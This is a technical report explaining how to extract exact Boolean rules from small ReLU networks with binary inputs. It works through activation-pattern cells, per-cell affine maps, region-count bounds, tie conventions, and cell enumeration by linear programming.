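# Extracting exact Boolean rules from small ReLU networks by enumerating activation-pattern cells

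## ReLU networks, binary inputs and exact rules

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into explicit if-then statements. A network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and its output on one input gives little idea of its output on another. Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s, and most have settled for rules that approximate the network. Exact rules, which give the same output as the network on every possible input, can be extracted in practice when the network has few hidden units and its inputs are all 0 or 1.

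The most common kind of hidden unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For any given input, a ReLU is either off, outputting zero, or on, computing a weighted sum. All inputs that switch the same units on and off form a cell, and the exact procedure relies on the fact that the whole network reduces to one linear formula inside each cell.

### A small classifier

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to an output. A hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the products and a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. A ReLU unit outputs the pre-activation if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active if its pre-activation is positive and inactive otherwise.

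The example network used from here on has four binary inputs, x1 to x4, and three hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3 + x4 − 1.5)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x4 − 1.5)
- y = h1 − 2h2 + 2h3 − 0.25

The class is 1 if y is positive and 0 otherwise. For the input 1110, x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 and x4 = 0. The first pre-activation is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so h1 = 1.5. The second is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so h2 = 0.5. The third is 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is negative, so h3 = 0. The output is y = 1.5 − 1 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the input belongs to class 1.

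### A classifier on bits is a Boolean function

Four bits have 2^4 = 16 combinations, and n bits have 2^n. The classifier outputs 0 or 1 for each combination, so it is a Boolean function, a map from strings of n bits to a single bit, even if it computes with real numbers internally. The same is true of other classifiers with binary inputs and outputs. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a probabilistic classifier that takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability of pregnancy and outputs yes if it is at least 0.90. Although the computation is numerical, the tests have only eight possible combinations of results, so a logical formula can describe the classifier completely.

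A truth table defines a Boolean function by listing the output for every combination of inputs. In *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger describe the corresponding extraction method, which runs the network on every combination and writes down one rule for each that turns the output on. The method is exact, but it needs 2^n runs for n inputs, which is more than a billion at 30 inputs, and the resulting rules are closer to a list than to an explanation.

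The vocabulary for shorter statements is easiest to learn on a single unit. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, consider a unit with inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 exactly when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. Such a function, true when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a constant, is a threshold function. Its truth table has eight rows:

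| A | B | C | weighted sum | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

A literal is an attribute or its negation: A, or ¬A ("not A"). A minterm is a conjunction that names every attribute once, so it is true for exactly one input; A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C (with ∧ for "and") is true only for 100. Joining the minterms of the four rows with output 1 by "or" (∨) gives a formula for the unit:

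(¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ C)

Any formula of this shape, an OR of ANDs of literals, is in disjunctive normal form (DNF).

The formula is longer than it needs to be. If A and B are both 1, the output is 1 whatever C is. A conjunction that guarantees an output of 1, as A ∧ B does, is called an implicant. Both of its literals are needed. With A alone, for example, the input 101 reaches only 0.10 and the output is 0. An implicant that stops being one when any literal is removed is called a prime implicant. This unit has three, and their disjunction, (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C), is the same function with half as many literals. The output is 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true.

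Fidelity is the fraction of inputs on which a set of rules and the network give the same class. Without A ∧ B, the last formula would misclassify only the input 111, for a fidelity of 7/8.

There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits, or 65,536 for n = 4. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) shows that ReLU networks can compute all of them, with a size that grows in proportion to 2^n in the worst case. Using ReLU units therefore doesn't by itself limit how complex the extracted formula can be, so a short formula is due to the particular network.

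### From attributes to bits

Few data sets are binary to begin with, so their attributes are usually one-hot coded. An attribute with k values becomes k inputs, exactly one of which is 1. Most bit strings then don't describe anything. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of months. Twelve bits have 4,096 combinations, but only 12 of them represent a month. The rest are inadmissible because they represent either no month or several at once.

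The admissible share of inputs shrinks fast as the number of attributes grows. Bader and colleagues tested their method on the Monks problems, an old benchmark about cartoon robots with six attributes: head shape (three values), body shape (three), smiling (two), object held (three), colour (four) and tie (two). One-hot coding turns these into 17 inputs with 131,072 combinations, of which only 432 describe a possible robot.

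Numerical attributes must also be divided into intervals. Darwiche's example is a decision tree that uses age and body mass index. Cutting age at 18 and 40 gives three intervals, and cutting the index at 25, 27 and 30 gives four. With one binary input per interval, there are seven inputs, and 12 of the 128 possible strings are admissible. The cuts are the thresholds the tree tests, so two people in the same intervals always get the same class. A neural network trained on raw ages has no such thresholds. Its class boundaries are usually oblique, so the age at which the class changes depends on the other attributes. Ages then have to be binned before training, and the rules describe a network that receives only the age interval. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, a rule-extraction algorithm for ReLU networks, therefore assume that every attribute is categorical or already binned.

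The network still computes a class for inadmissible strings, but Gorji and Rubin propose to ignore it. They treat the classifier as a partial Boolean function with a third value, "don't care", on inadmissible inputs, and they let an implicant cover any of those inputs. Their smallest example is the function that is true when x1 and x2 are equal. Its prime implicants are x1 ∧ x2 and ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2. If x2 = 1 whenever x1 = 1, the input 10 never occurs, so x1 alone guarantees that the function is true, and so does ¬x2 alone.

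Existing methods can compute these shorter implicants. If κ is a formula for the admissible inputs and φ a formula for class 1, they are the ordinary prime implicants of "κ implies φ". Counting inadmissible inputs as class 0 amounts to using "κ and φ" instead, and Gorji and Rubin show that this gives the least concise implicants of all.

The inputs of the example network stand for four unrelated yes/no attributes, so all 16 combinations are admissible.

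### What "exact" claims

Rules are exact when they give the same class as the network on every admissible input, that is, when their fidelity on those inputs is 1. If the network misclassifies one of these inputs, exact rules misclassify it too, which is what an auditor looking for the network's mistakes would want.

Much of the literature uses "fidelity" to mean something weaker than agreement on every input. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, present TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying a network. They define fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and network agree, and report values from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on Congressional voting records. Even a score of 100% would have left most inputs unexamined, since the voting data have 435 examples, while their 15 yes/no attributes have 32,768 combinations.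 Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, avoids the terms "fidelity" and "completeness" because authors often use them to mean agreement with the training data.

Improving accuracy can even reduce fidelity, because rules that outperform their network on a test set must disagree with it on some of the examples. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extracted rules that did at least as well as the original networks on unseen DNA sequences, and significantly better in earlier tests. They suspect that extraction removed some overfitting, which may be a good reason to prefer the rules.

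Methods that use activation patterns can also be approximate. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) record which units are on for the inputs of a class. With their threshold at 0.95, a unit counts as on for the class if at least 95% of the class's inputs activate it. This lets them handle large image classifiers, but the resulting rules are approximate.

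Exact rules are possible here because the inputs are binary. Wurm proves that no finite set of rules of the usual types can determine a ReLU network's output over real-valued inputs unless that output is constant, because one can always shift the function slightly inside some small box without breaking any rule. Binary inputs are only the corners of a box, so a finite table can specify the output. However, Wurm also shows that checking whether given rules hold is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks on real inputs and for networks of on/off units on binary ones. This makes it as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, a task for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method, so the approach is restricted to small networks.

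### Hidden units as switches

Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, date the standard taxonomy of rule-extraction methods to 1995. The division that has lasted is between decompositional and pedagogical methods. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit from its weights and then combine them. Pedagogical methods, which include TREPAN and printing the truth table, treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs.

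The exact methods for ReLU networks grew out of decompositional rule extraction. *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced the KT algorithm, which searches for combinations of inputs that confirm or rule out a unit's output. *Rule generation from neural networks* (Fu, 1994) added a formal proof that the interpretation is sound. Towell and Shavlik describe the basic form of such a search, which they call SUBSET. It finds every set of incoming links whose weights guarantee that the unit's total input exceeds its threshold. Since a unit with n links has 2^n sets of links, they judged the full search impossible to carry out.

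Their own method looks for groups of similar weights instead. In their example, a unit has a threshold of 10.9, three links of weight about 6.1 (from A, C and F) and four of about 1.1. One heavy link plus all four light ones adds up to 10.5, just below the threshold, while two heavy links alone add up to 12.2. The light links therefore never change the result, and the unit reduces to "at least two of A, C and F".

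Tsukimoto (2000), in *Extracting rules from trained neural networks*, extended the approach to any network whose units have a monotone output function, such as the sigmoid, by approximating each unit with a Boolean function. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020) write in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* that the user has to cap the length of the conjunctions in advance, and that too low a cap may yield no function while a high one may take too long.

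All of these methods treat a hidden unit as a switch. Towell and Shavlik state the assumption that units are always close to 1 or close to 0, and report that it held in their networks, which they had initially built from rules. Bader and colleagues enforced it by repeatedly doubling the weights of a trained network until its units behaved like switches.

Decomposition is exact when the assumption holds strictly. Shi and colleagues explain that a unit with a step activation maps bits to a bit, so the next layer also receives bits, and every unit in the network is a Boolean function of its own inputs. Bader and colleagues prove that their extraction is sound and complete for such networks.

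An inactive ReLU unit outputs 0, but an active one outputs a value that varies with its input, so treating the unit as binary can change the network's answer. In the example network, h1 is 0.5 if only one of x1 and x2 is 1, and 1.5 if both are. If every active unit output 1 instead, the network's output on the input 1110 would be 1 − 2 − 0.25 = −1.25, which is class 0, while the original network gives class 1.

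Choosing better output weights would not help. The input 0110 also activates h1 and h2 and leaves h3 inactive, but y = 0.5 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.75, so its class is 0. Two inputs with the same activation pattern therefore belong to different classes, and no function of the pattern can classify both correctly. The inputs 1011 and 1111, which activate all three units, form another such pair. Any rules that depend only on which units are active must misclassify at least two of the 16 inputs, so their fidelity is at most 0.875.

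The repair is to keep the switch settings and attach to them the linear formula that holds under those settings. With h1 and h2 active and h3 inactive, substituting the pre-activations into the output gives

y = (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 2(x2 + x3 + x4 − 1.5) − 0.25 = x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 2x4 + 2.25

The cell's formula gives 0.25 on 1110 and −0.75 on 0110, as it should, so it separates the two inputs even though they lie in the same cell. Inside the cell, class 1 is a threshold function of the original inputs, which the older methods could already turn into logic.

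The change also avoids an objection that Thrun raised against unit-by-unit extraction in the 1990s. He pointed out that when a network spreads its internal representation over many units, a single hidden unit typically does not represent a clear logical entity. Extraction by cells does not require hidden units to represent one, because its rules use only the inputs.

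## How hidden units divide the input space into cells

The formula y = x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 2x4 + 2.25 describes the example network only where h1 and h2 are active and h3 is inactive. Rewriting the whole network this way requires knowing which inputs share each activation pattern and which formula holds for them, both of which the weights determine. The geometry is easiest to see if the inputs can take any real value, with the binary inputs as particular points.

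### One hidden layer

A unit in the first hidden layer has the pre-activation w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of its inputs. The points where the pre-activation equals 0 form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. The hyperplane is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The unit is active on one side of it and inactive on the other.

An activation pattern selects one side of each hyperplane. For the pattern 110 in the example network, the conditions are

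x1 + x2 > 0.5, x2 + x3 + x4 > 1.5 and x1 + x4 ≤ 1.5,

and the cell consists of the points that satisfy all three. Each condition on its own describes a half-space. *REALM* (2026), a method that groups cells into a few interpretable regimes, defines a cell in the same way, as an intersection of finitely many half-spaces and hence a convex polyhedron. Convex means that the line segment between any two points of the cell stays inside it. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a segment, so if it exceeds a threshold at both ends, it exceeds it everywhere in between. Every point has exactly one activation pattern, so the cells don't overlap and leave no gaps.

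To get the formula for a cell, put the weights of the hidden units into a matrix W, one row per unit, and their biases into a vector b. Let v be the row of output weights and c the output bias. The network then computes y = v ReLU(Wx + b) + c, where ReLU acts on each unit separately. Now let D be the diagonal matrix with the activation pattern on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Inside the cell, ReLU(Wx + b) = D(Wx + b), because a 1 on the diagonal keeps the pre-activation of an active unit and a 0 replaces that of an inactive unit by 0. Hence

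y = vD(Wx + b) + c = (vDW)x + (vDb + c).

This is an affine map, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In the example network, v = (1, −2, 2), and for the pattern 101, vD = (1, 0, 2). The coefficients are 1·(1, 1, 0, 0) + 2·(1, 0, 0, 1) = (3, 1, 0, 2), and the constant is −0.5 − 3 − 0.25 = −3.75.

### The cells of the example network

The weight vectors of h1, h2 and h3 are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1). They are linearly independent, so the three pre-activations can take any combination of values. All 2^3 = 8 patterns therefore occur somewhere in four-dimensional space.

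Binary inputs are the corners of the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and only six of the eight cells meet the cube. If h3 is active, then x1 + x4 > 1.5. Inside the cube x4 is at most 1, so x1 is above 0.5, and since x2 is at least 0, h1 must be active too. That rules out the patterns 001 and 011. Both occur outside the cube, for instance at (0, 0, −1, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 2). The other six cells have these affine maps:

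| Pattern (h1 h2 h3) | Affine map | A binary input in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | y = −0.25 | 0000 |
| 100 | y = x1 + x2 − 0.75 | 1000 |
| 010 | y = −2x2 − 2x3 − 2x4 + 2.75 | 0011 |
| 110 | y = x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 2x4 + 2.25 | 1110 |
| 101 | y = 3x1 + x2 + 2x4 − 3.75 | 1001 |
| 111 | y = 3x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 0.75 | 1011 |

In cell 000 the output is constant, so every input there belongs to class 0. In cell 111, x4 does not affect the output because its contributions through h2 and h3 cancel, although it still helps determine whether an input lies in that cell.

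Researchers often count only the cells within a bounded domain when only part of the input space matters. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines the number of linear regions relative to a domain of interest. For binary inputs, the unit cube is a natural domain, but a cell can overlap the cube without containing any of its corners, which are the binary inputs. For example, two units with pre-activations x1 − 0.25 and x1 − 0.75 create the cell 0.25 < x1 ≤ 0.75, which passes through the middle of the cube but contains no corner.

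### Several hidden layers

With two hidden layers, each layer gets its own diagonal matrix. Write D1 and D2 for the two parts of the pattern. The first layer outputs D1(W1x + b1), so the pre-activations of the second layer are W2D1(W1x + b1) + b2. Once D1 is fixed, these are again affine in x, and the output is

y = vD2(W2D1(W1x + b1) + b2) + c.

The coefficients of x are vD2W2D1W1, and the constant is vD2W2D1b1 + vD2b2 + c. Each further layer inserts another weight matrix and another diagonal matrix. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) write out the product for any depth in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* and call the result a local linear model.

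Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, go through the layers in order to show that the definition of the cell is not circular, even though the second-layer conditions use a pattern that the input determines. The first-layer conditions involve only the weights and x. An input that satisfies them has the first-layer pattern D1, so the second-layer formulas are correct for that input, and the same argument applies to each later layer. A string of 0s and 1s is therefore a pattern of the network exactly when its inequalities have a common solution.

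Their example has two inputs, here p and q, and two hidden layers of three units, with all biases 0. The first layer computes u1 = ReLU(p), u2 = ReLU(q) and u3 = ReLU(−q). The second computes ReLU(−u1 + u2 − u3), ReLU(u2) and ReLU(u3), and the output is the first of these minus the second plus the third. In the pattern 110110, the first half requires p > 0, q > 0 and −q ≤ 0, so u1 = p, u2 = q and u3 = 0. The second-layer pre-activations are then q − p, q and 0, so the second half adds the condition q > p. The cell is the wedge 0 < p < q, where the output is (q − p) − q + 0 = −p.

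The boundary of a second-layer unit is piecewise linear rather than a single hyperplane. For example, a small network from Sudjianto and colleagues has two inputs, two first-layer units and four second-layer units. The boundaries of the first-layer units, where their pre-activations z1 and z2 equal zero, cross at right angles and divide the plane into four quarters. One second-layer unit has pre-activation ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)/4 − 0.3. Where both first-layer units are active, its boundary is the slanted line z1 + z2/4 = 0.3. Where only the first is active, the boundary is z1 = 0.3, and where only the second is active, it is z2 = 1.2. The three pieces join into one line with two bends.

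*On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2026) gives a formula that explains why the pieces join. Suppose a later unit has pre-activation g while an earlier unit, with pre-activation z, is inactive. When the earlier unit switches on, the later unit's pre-activation becomes g + λz, where λ is the combined weight of the connections from the earlier unit to the later one. The two expressions agree on the earlier unit's boundary, where z = 0. In the small network, crossing z2 = 0 changes z1 − 0.3 into z1 − 0.3 + z2/4, so λ is 1/4.

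A unit's boundary can also consist of separate pieces. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with a single input x1. The first layer has the units ReLU(x1) and ReLU(1 − x1), and the second layer has the unit ReLU(4 ReLU(x1) + 2 ReLU(1 − x1) − 3). The second-layer unit is inactive between −0.5 and 0.5 and active on both sides, so its boundary consists of two separate points.

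The cells are still convex, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove for networks of any depth in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They also show that, for almost all weights, a later unit's boundary follows a single hyperplane inside each cell of the preceding layers, so it bends only where it meets an earlier unit's boundary.

### How many cells there can be

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N cells, because a pattern is a string of N bits. For one hidden layer with m units and n inputs, there is a sharper bound:

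C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, min(n, m)),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m units. Serra and colleagues attribute it to Zaslavsky (1975) and note that hyperplanes reach it exactly when they are in general position, which roughly means that shifting them slightly doesn't change the number of cells.

*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) proves the bound by adding one hyperplane at a time. A new hyperplane adds one cell for each cell that it cuts in two. The cells it cuts correspond to the pieces into which the older hyperplanes divide the new one, which is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions. If R(m, n) is the maximum for m hyperplanes in n dimensions, then

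R(m, n) = R(m − 1, n) + R(m − 1, n − 1).

*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) points out the resemblance to Pascal's triangle, which explains why the solution is a sum of binomial coefficients.

Three lines in a plane make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 cells, so at least one of the eight patterns is always missing. In four dimensions, three hyperplanes can make 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 cells, the number in the example network. When there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2^m, so the sharper bound is no lower than the number of patterns. With ten units and four inputs, the sum is 386, compared with 1,024 patterns.

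Serra and colleagues also show that the bound holds when n is replaced by the rank of the weight matrix, the number of linearly independent rows. This matters when units compare the same quantity with different thresholds. Three units with pre-activations x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 minus 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 have parallel hyperplanes, so the rank is 1 and there are 1 + 3 = 4 cells, however many inputs there are.

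In deeper networks, inactive units reduce the number of cells that later layers can add. The small network of Sudjianto and colleagues has two units in its first layer and four in its second, which allows 2^6 = 64 conceivable patterns, but it has only 22 cells. Where both first-layer units are active, the four second-layer units divide a two-dimensional quadrant into 11 cells, the most that four lines can make. In each of the two regions where only one first-layer unit is active, only one quantity varies, so the four boundaries are parallel and make five cells. Where both are inactive, the second layer receives constant input, so there is one cell. The weights rule out the other patterns. Where only z1 reaches the second layer, for example, the second-layer units switch on one after another as z1 passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, so the last two can't be active while the first two are inactive.

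The general bound of Serra and colleagues is calculated the same way, layer by layer, and is also 22 for this architecture. Stargalla and colleagues note that the bound applies to cells of full dimension.

For a fixed number of hidden units, arranging them in more layers can raise or lower the maximum number of cells. A figure in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows three first-layer units dividing the plane into seven cells. The boundary of a single second-layer unit forms a closed ring through six of them, splitting each in two and making 13 cells in total, while four units in one layer could make at most 11. Serra and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, a single layer can have more cells than several equally wide layers with the same total number of units. With four inputs and four units, for example,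 one layer can reach 16 cells, while their upper bound for two layers of two units is 11.

These maxima are poor estimates of the number of cells in a typical network. Hanin and Rolnick counted cells on two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. The count started near half the square of the number of units and changed little during training. Their theorem bounds the average number of cells in a cube by a polynomial in the number of units, N, but only if the units outnumber the inputs. Otherwise the bound is 2^N, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a small network with many binary attributes.

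The number of cells is also large in practice. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with 160 hidden units on credit data with 35 features, and the about 7,900 training records occupied 7,423 different cells. A list with one rule per occupied cell would hardly be shorter than the data. Even counting all the cells of a network is intractable in general.

### When a pre-activation is exactly 0

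A unit is tied when its pre-activation is exactly 0, which means the input lies on the unit's boundary. A tied unit outputs 0, so this report counts it as inactive, and Stargalla and colleagues use the same rule. The choice doesn't affect the network's output, because the unit's entry in the diagonal matrix, whether 0 or 1, multiplies a pre-activation of 0. For instance, the affine maps for the patterns 100 and 110 differ by 2(x2 + x3 + x4 − 1.5), which is 0 on the hyperplane between the two cells. For the extracted rules to be exact, each input must belong to exactly one cell.

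Conventions differ on ties, where an input gives a unit a pre-activation of exactly 0. Hanin and Rolnick require pre-activations to be strictly positive or strictly negative, which leaves tied inputs without a cell. Gaines and Bi record a third sign for ties. Sudjianto and colleagues define a unit as active when its pre-activation is at least 0, but treat 0 as inactive in their small network. These differences rarely matter for real-valued data, because boundaries normally have no volume, but large numbers of binary inputs can lie on boundaries.

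If h1 had bias −1 instead of −0.5, its pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1 would be 0 whenever exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, which is the case for 8 of the 16 inputs. Under strict inequalities, these inputs would belong to no cell, and the rules would give them no class. If both sides included the boundary, these inputs would be counted twice.

With integer weights, a weighted sum of bits can take only a few values, so ties are common. With ten inputs and weights of 1 or −1, the 1,024 binary input vectors produce only 11 different sums, and an integer bias can bring any one of them to zero.

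In 1943, Littlewood and Offord asked how often a sum of nonzero numbers with random signs can hit a given value. The answer gives the largest possible share of ties for one unit. *Geometric Littlewood-Offord problems via lattice point counting* (2025) credits Erdős with the precise answer. *On the counting problem in inverse Littlewood–Offord theory* (2019) gives it as C(n, ⌊n/2⌋)/2^n, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down, and notes that equal weights reach it. Replacing random signs with random bits only rescales and shifts the sum, so the same limit holds for a hidden unit with n nonzero weights. The limit is 50% for two inputs, about 25% for ten and about 8% for a hundred. With several hidden units, the share of inputs that tie in at least one unit can be higher.

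Trained weights are rarely integers, but rounding can still make a pre-activation exactly 0. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) reports a case in the first layer at iteration 65 of a training run in 32-bit arithmetic. The smallest absolute pre-activations in each batch were already between 10^−6 and 10^−8, near the limit of the number format. With 64-bit numbers, the resulting difference between training runs disappeared.

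In later layers, the inputs that produce a tie (a pre-activation of 0) can fill a region with volume. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, describe a first layer that computes ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), followed by a unit that adds them with positive weights and no bias. Its pre-activation is exactly 0 wherever neither x1 nor x2 is positive. They prove that almost all choices of weights avoid such cases, but a network with zero biases can easily be an exception. In the two-input network of Stargalla and colleagues, every input produces a tie because the second layer receives ReLU(q) and ReLU(−q) separately, and at least one of them is always 0. Defining cells by strict inequalities would therefore leave that network with no cells.

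In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) study the effect of strictness in networks without biases. They show that sampling only inputs without ties can miss patterns that belong to full-dimensional cells. With one hidden layer, this can happen only if some unit's weights are all 0.

The one-layer bound also covers cells without volume. If we pick one point from each cell and lower every bias by less than the smallest positive pre-activation at those points, every pattern still occurs. Each pattern now has a cell of full dimension, so the bound applies.

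In the example network, no hidden pre-activation is 0 at a binary input, because the weights are integers and the hidden biases end in .5. A tie in the output would be more serious than one in a hidden unit, since the class would depend on the convention, which here assigns y = 0 to class 0. The output bias of −0.25 prevents such a tie because the rest of y is always a multiple of 0.5.

### Six definitions of a linear region

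Much of the literature speaks of linear regions, and authors mean different things by the term. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use that don't agree. Their two-input network separates most of them:

| Definition | What counts as a region | Number in the two-input network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| 2. Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | 5 |
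| 3. Convex region | A full-dimensional polyhedron in a subdivision with an affine map on each piece, using as few pieces as possible | 4 |
| 4. Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
| 5. Closed connected region | A largest closed connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | 3 |
| 6. Affine region | A largest full-dimensional set on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 |

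Two of the seven activation regions are rays along the line q = 0, one for p ≤ 0 and one for p > 0. They have no area, which leaves five proper activation regions. The output is 0 on one of these, −p on another and −q on the remaining three. Those three together form an area wider than a half-plane. This area is connected but not convex, so it counts as one region under definitions 4 to 6 and as two under definition 3.

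The number of regions never increases from definition 1 to definition 6, and it can decrease at each step. Another function in the same paper has nine open connected regions, eight closed connected regions and seven affine regions. The first two definitions depend on the network's weights, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. Mixing up the definitions has caused errors. For instance, Stargalla and colleagues point out that Wang's algorithm for closed connected regions doesn't always produce them, because such a region need not be a union of closed-off activation regions.

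For the example network, all six definitions give a count of 8 on the whole input space. The network's weight vectors are linearly independent and no output weight is 0, so no two activation patterns have the same affine map.

Rule extraction needs activation regions, which are the cells as defined here, because only they put every binary input in exactly one region. In the two-input network, proper activation regions would omit 00 and 10, which lie on the two rays. Open connected regions would omit 00, 01 and 11, where the function changes slope. Closed connected regions overlap, so 00 and 10 would each belong to both the region with output 0 and the region with output −q.

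Cells are also the easiest regions to express in logic. Running the network once on an input gives its activation pattern, and the cell for that pattern is a conjunction of linear inequalities, one per hidden unit. A non-convex region would also need an "or". Neighbouring cells may share an affine map, as the three with output −q do, so rules written cell by cell are correct but can be longer than necessary.

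## Finding the cells that exist

Running the network on an input gives one activation pattern, but a complete set of rules needs every pattern that occurs. Several methods find which of the 2^m conceivable patterns for m hidden units occur by working with the inequalities that define the cells. This takes a lot of computation when there are many hidden units. The alternative is to run the network on all 2^n settings of its n binary inputs and collect the patterns that appear, which becomes slow as n grows.

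### Testing one pattern

A pattern occurs if its inequalities have a common solution. Linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities, can check this in polynomial time. For binary inputs, the inequalities 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1 confine the search to the unit cube. A one-hot attribute with three values adds the equation x1 + x2 + x3 = 1, which excludes the invalid binary inputs.

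Linear programs allow only ≤ and ≥, but an active unit needs a pre-activation strictly above 0. In the example network, the pattern 011 requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, x2 + x3 + x4 > 1.5 and x1 + x4 > 1.5, and no point of the cube satisfies all three. If ≥ replaces >, however, the point (0.5, 0, 1, 1) does. The pattern 001 is also empty but passes the loosened test at (0.5, 0, 0, 1), so the test would report eight cells in the cube instead of six.

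Stargalla and colleagues avoid the error by maximising the pre-activation of each active unit in turn over the loosened cell. If one of the maxima is 0, no point has the pattern. If all are positive, the average of the points that attain them makes every active unit's pre-activation positive, so the pattern occurs. A single linear program can run the same test by adding a variable t, requiring every active pre-activation to be at least t, and maximising t up to a limit of 1. The pattern occurs exactly when the largest t is positive. For 011 in the cube, the largest t is 0, so the pattern does not occur.

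Any tolerance for rounding errors should favour keeping cells. Discarding an occupied cell by mistake leaves its inputs without a rule, whereas keeping an empty one only wastes work.

### Trying all patterns or growing them

The simplest algorithm tests all 2^m activation patterns, using one linear program for each. It takes the weights, the biases and the inequalities that define the domain, and returns each pattern that occurs, along with a point that produces it. For the example network, eight linear programs find the six cells. A network with twenty units needs about a million programs, and one with forty units needs about a trillion.

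Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, note that testing every first-layer pattern wastes little effort if the first layer has no more units than there are inputs and most of the hyperplanes cross inside the domain, because nearly every pattern then occurs. The tests are independent, so many processors can share them. In their program, each processor takes a first-layer pattern from a common queue, tests it, and finds all the cells that later layers make inside it. They report running times proportional to the number of cells, on networks larger than any in earlier work on enumeration.

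When most patterns do not occur, building them up one unit at a time takes less computation. The algorithm stores a point for each partial pattern. When it adds a unit, the stored point already lies on one side of the new hyperplane, so the extension to that side needs no test. The algorithm solves one linear program to check whether the partial pattern's cell also contains points on the other side. If it doesn't, the algorithm drops every pattern that begins with the empty extension.

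Suppose the search adds the units of the example network in the order h3, h1, h2 and starts from the input 0000. That input makes h3 inactive, and one program shows that h3 can also be active. Adding h1 takes two more programs, which show that h1 can take either state while h3 is inactive but must be active while h3 is active. This leaves three partial patterns. Adding h2 takes one program for each, and h2 can take either state in all three, so the search finds six cells with six programs. In the order h1, h2, h3, it takes seven programs, because the conflict between an inactive h1 and an active h3 appears only at the last unit.

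Every surviving partial pattern contains at least one complete cell, so no stage has more partial patterns than the final number of cells. Each partial pattern requires one program, so the search solves at most m programs per cell. When cells are few, the total is far below the 2^m programs needed to test every pattern. Even if every pattern occurs, the search solves 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 programs, which is one fewer.

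*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) compares this kind of search with random sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and collects their activation patterns. Both methods ran for the same time on single layers with random weights. With 256 units and two inputs, sampling found about 96% of the cells. With 128 units and eight inputs, it found 35% of the 386,566 cells that enumeration found. Sampling tends to miss small cells, and their number grows with the number of inputs.

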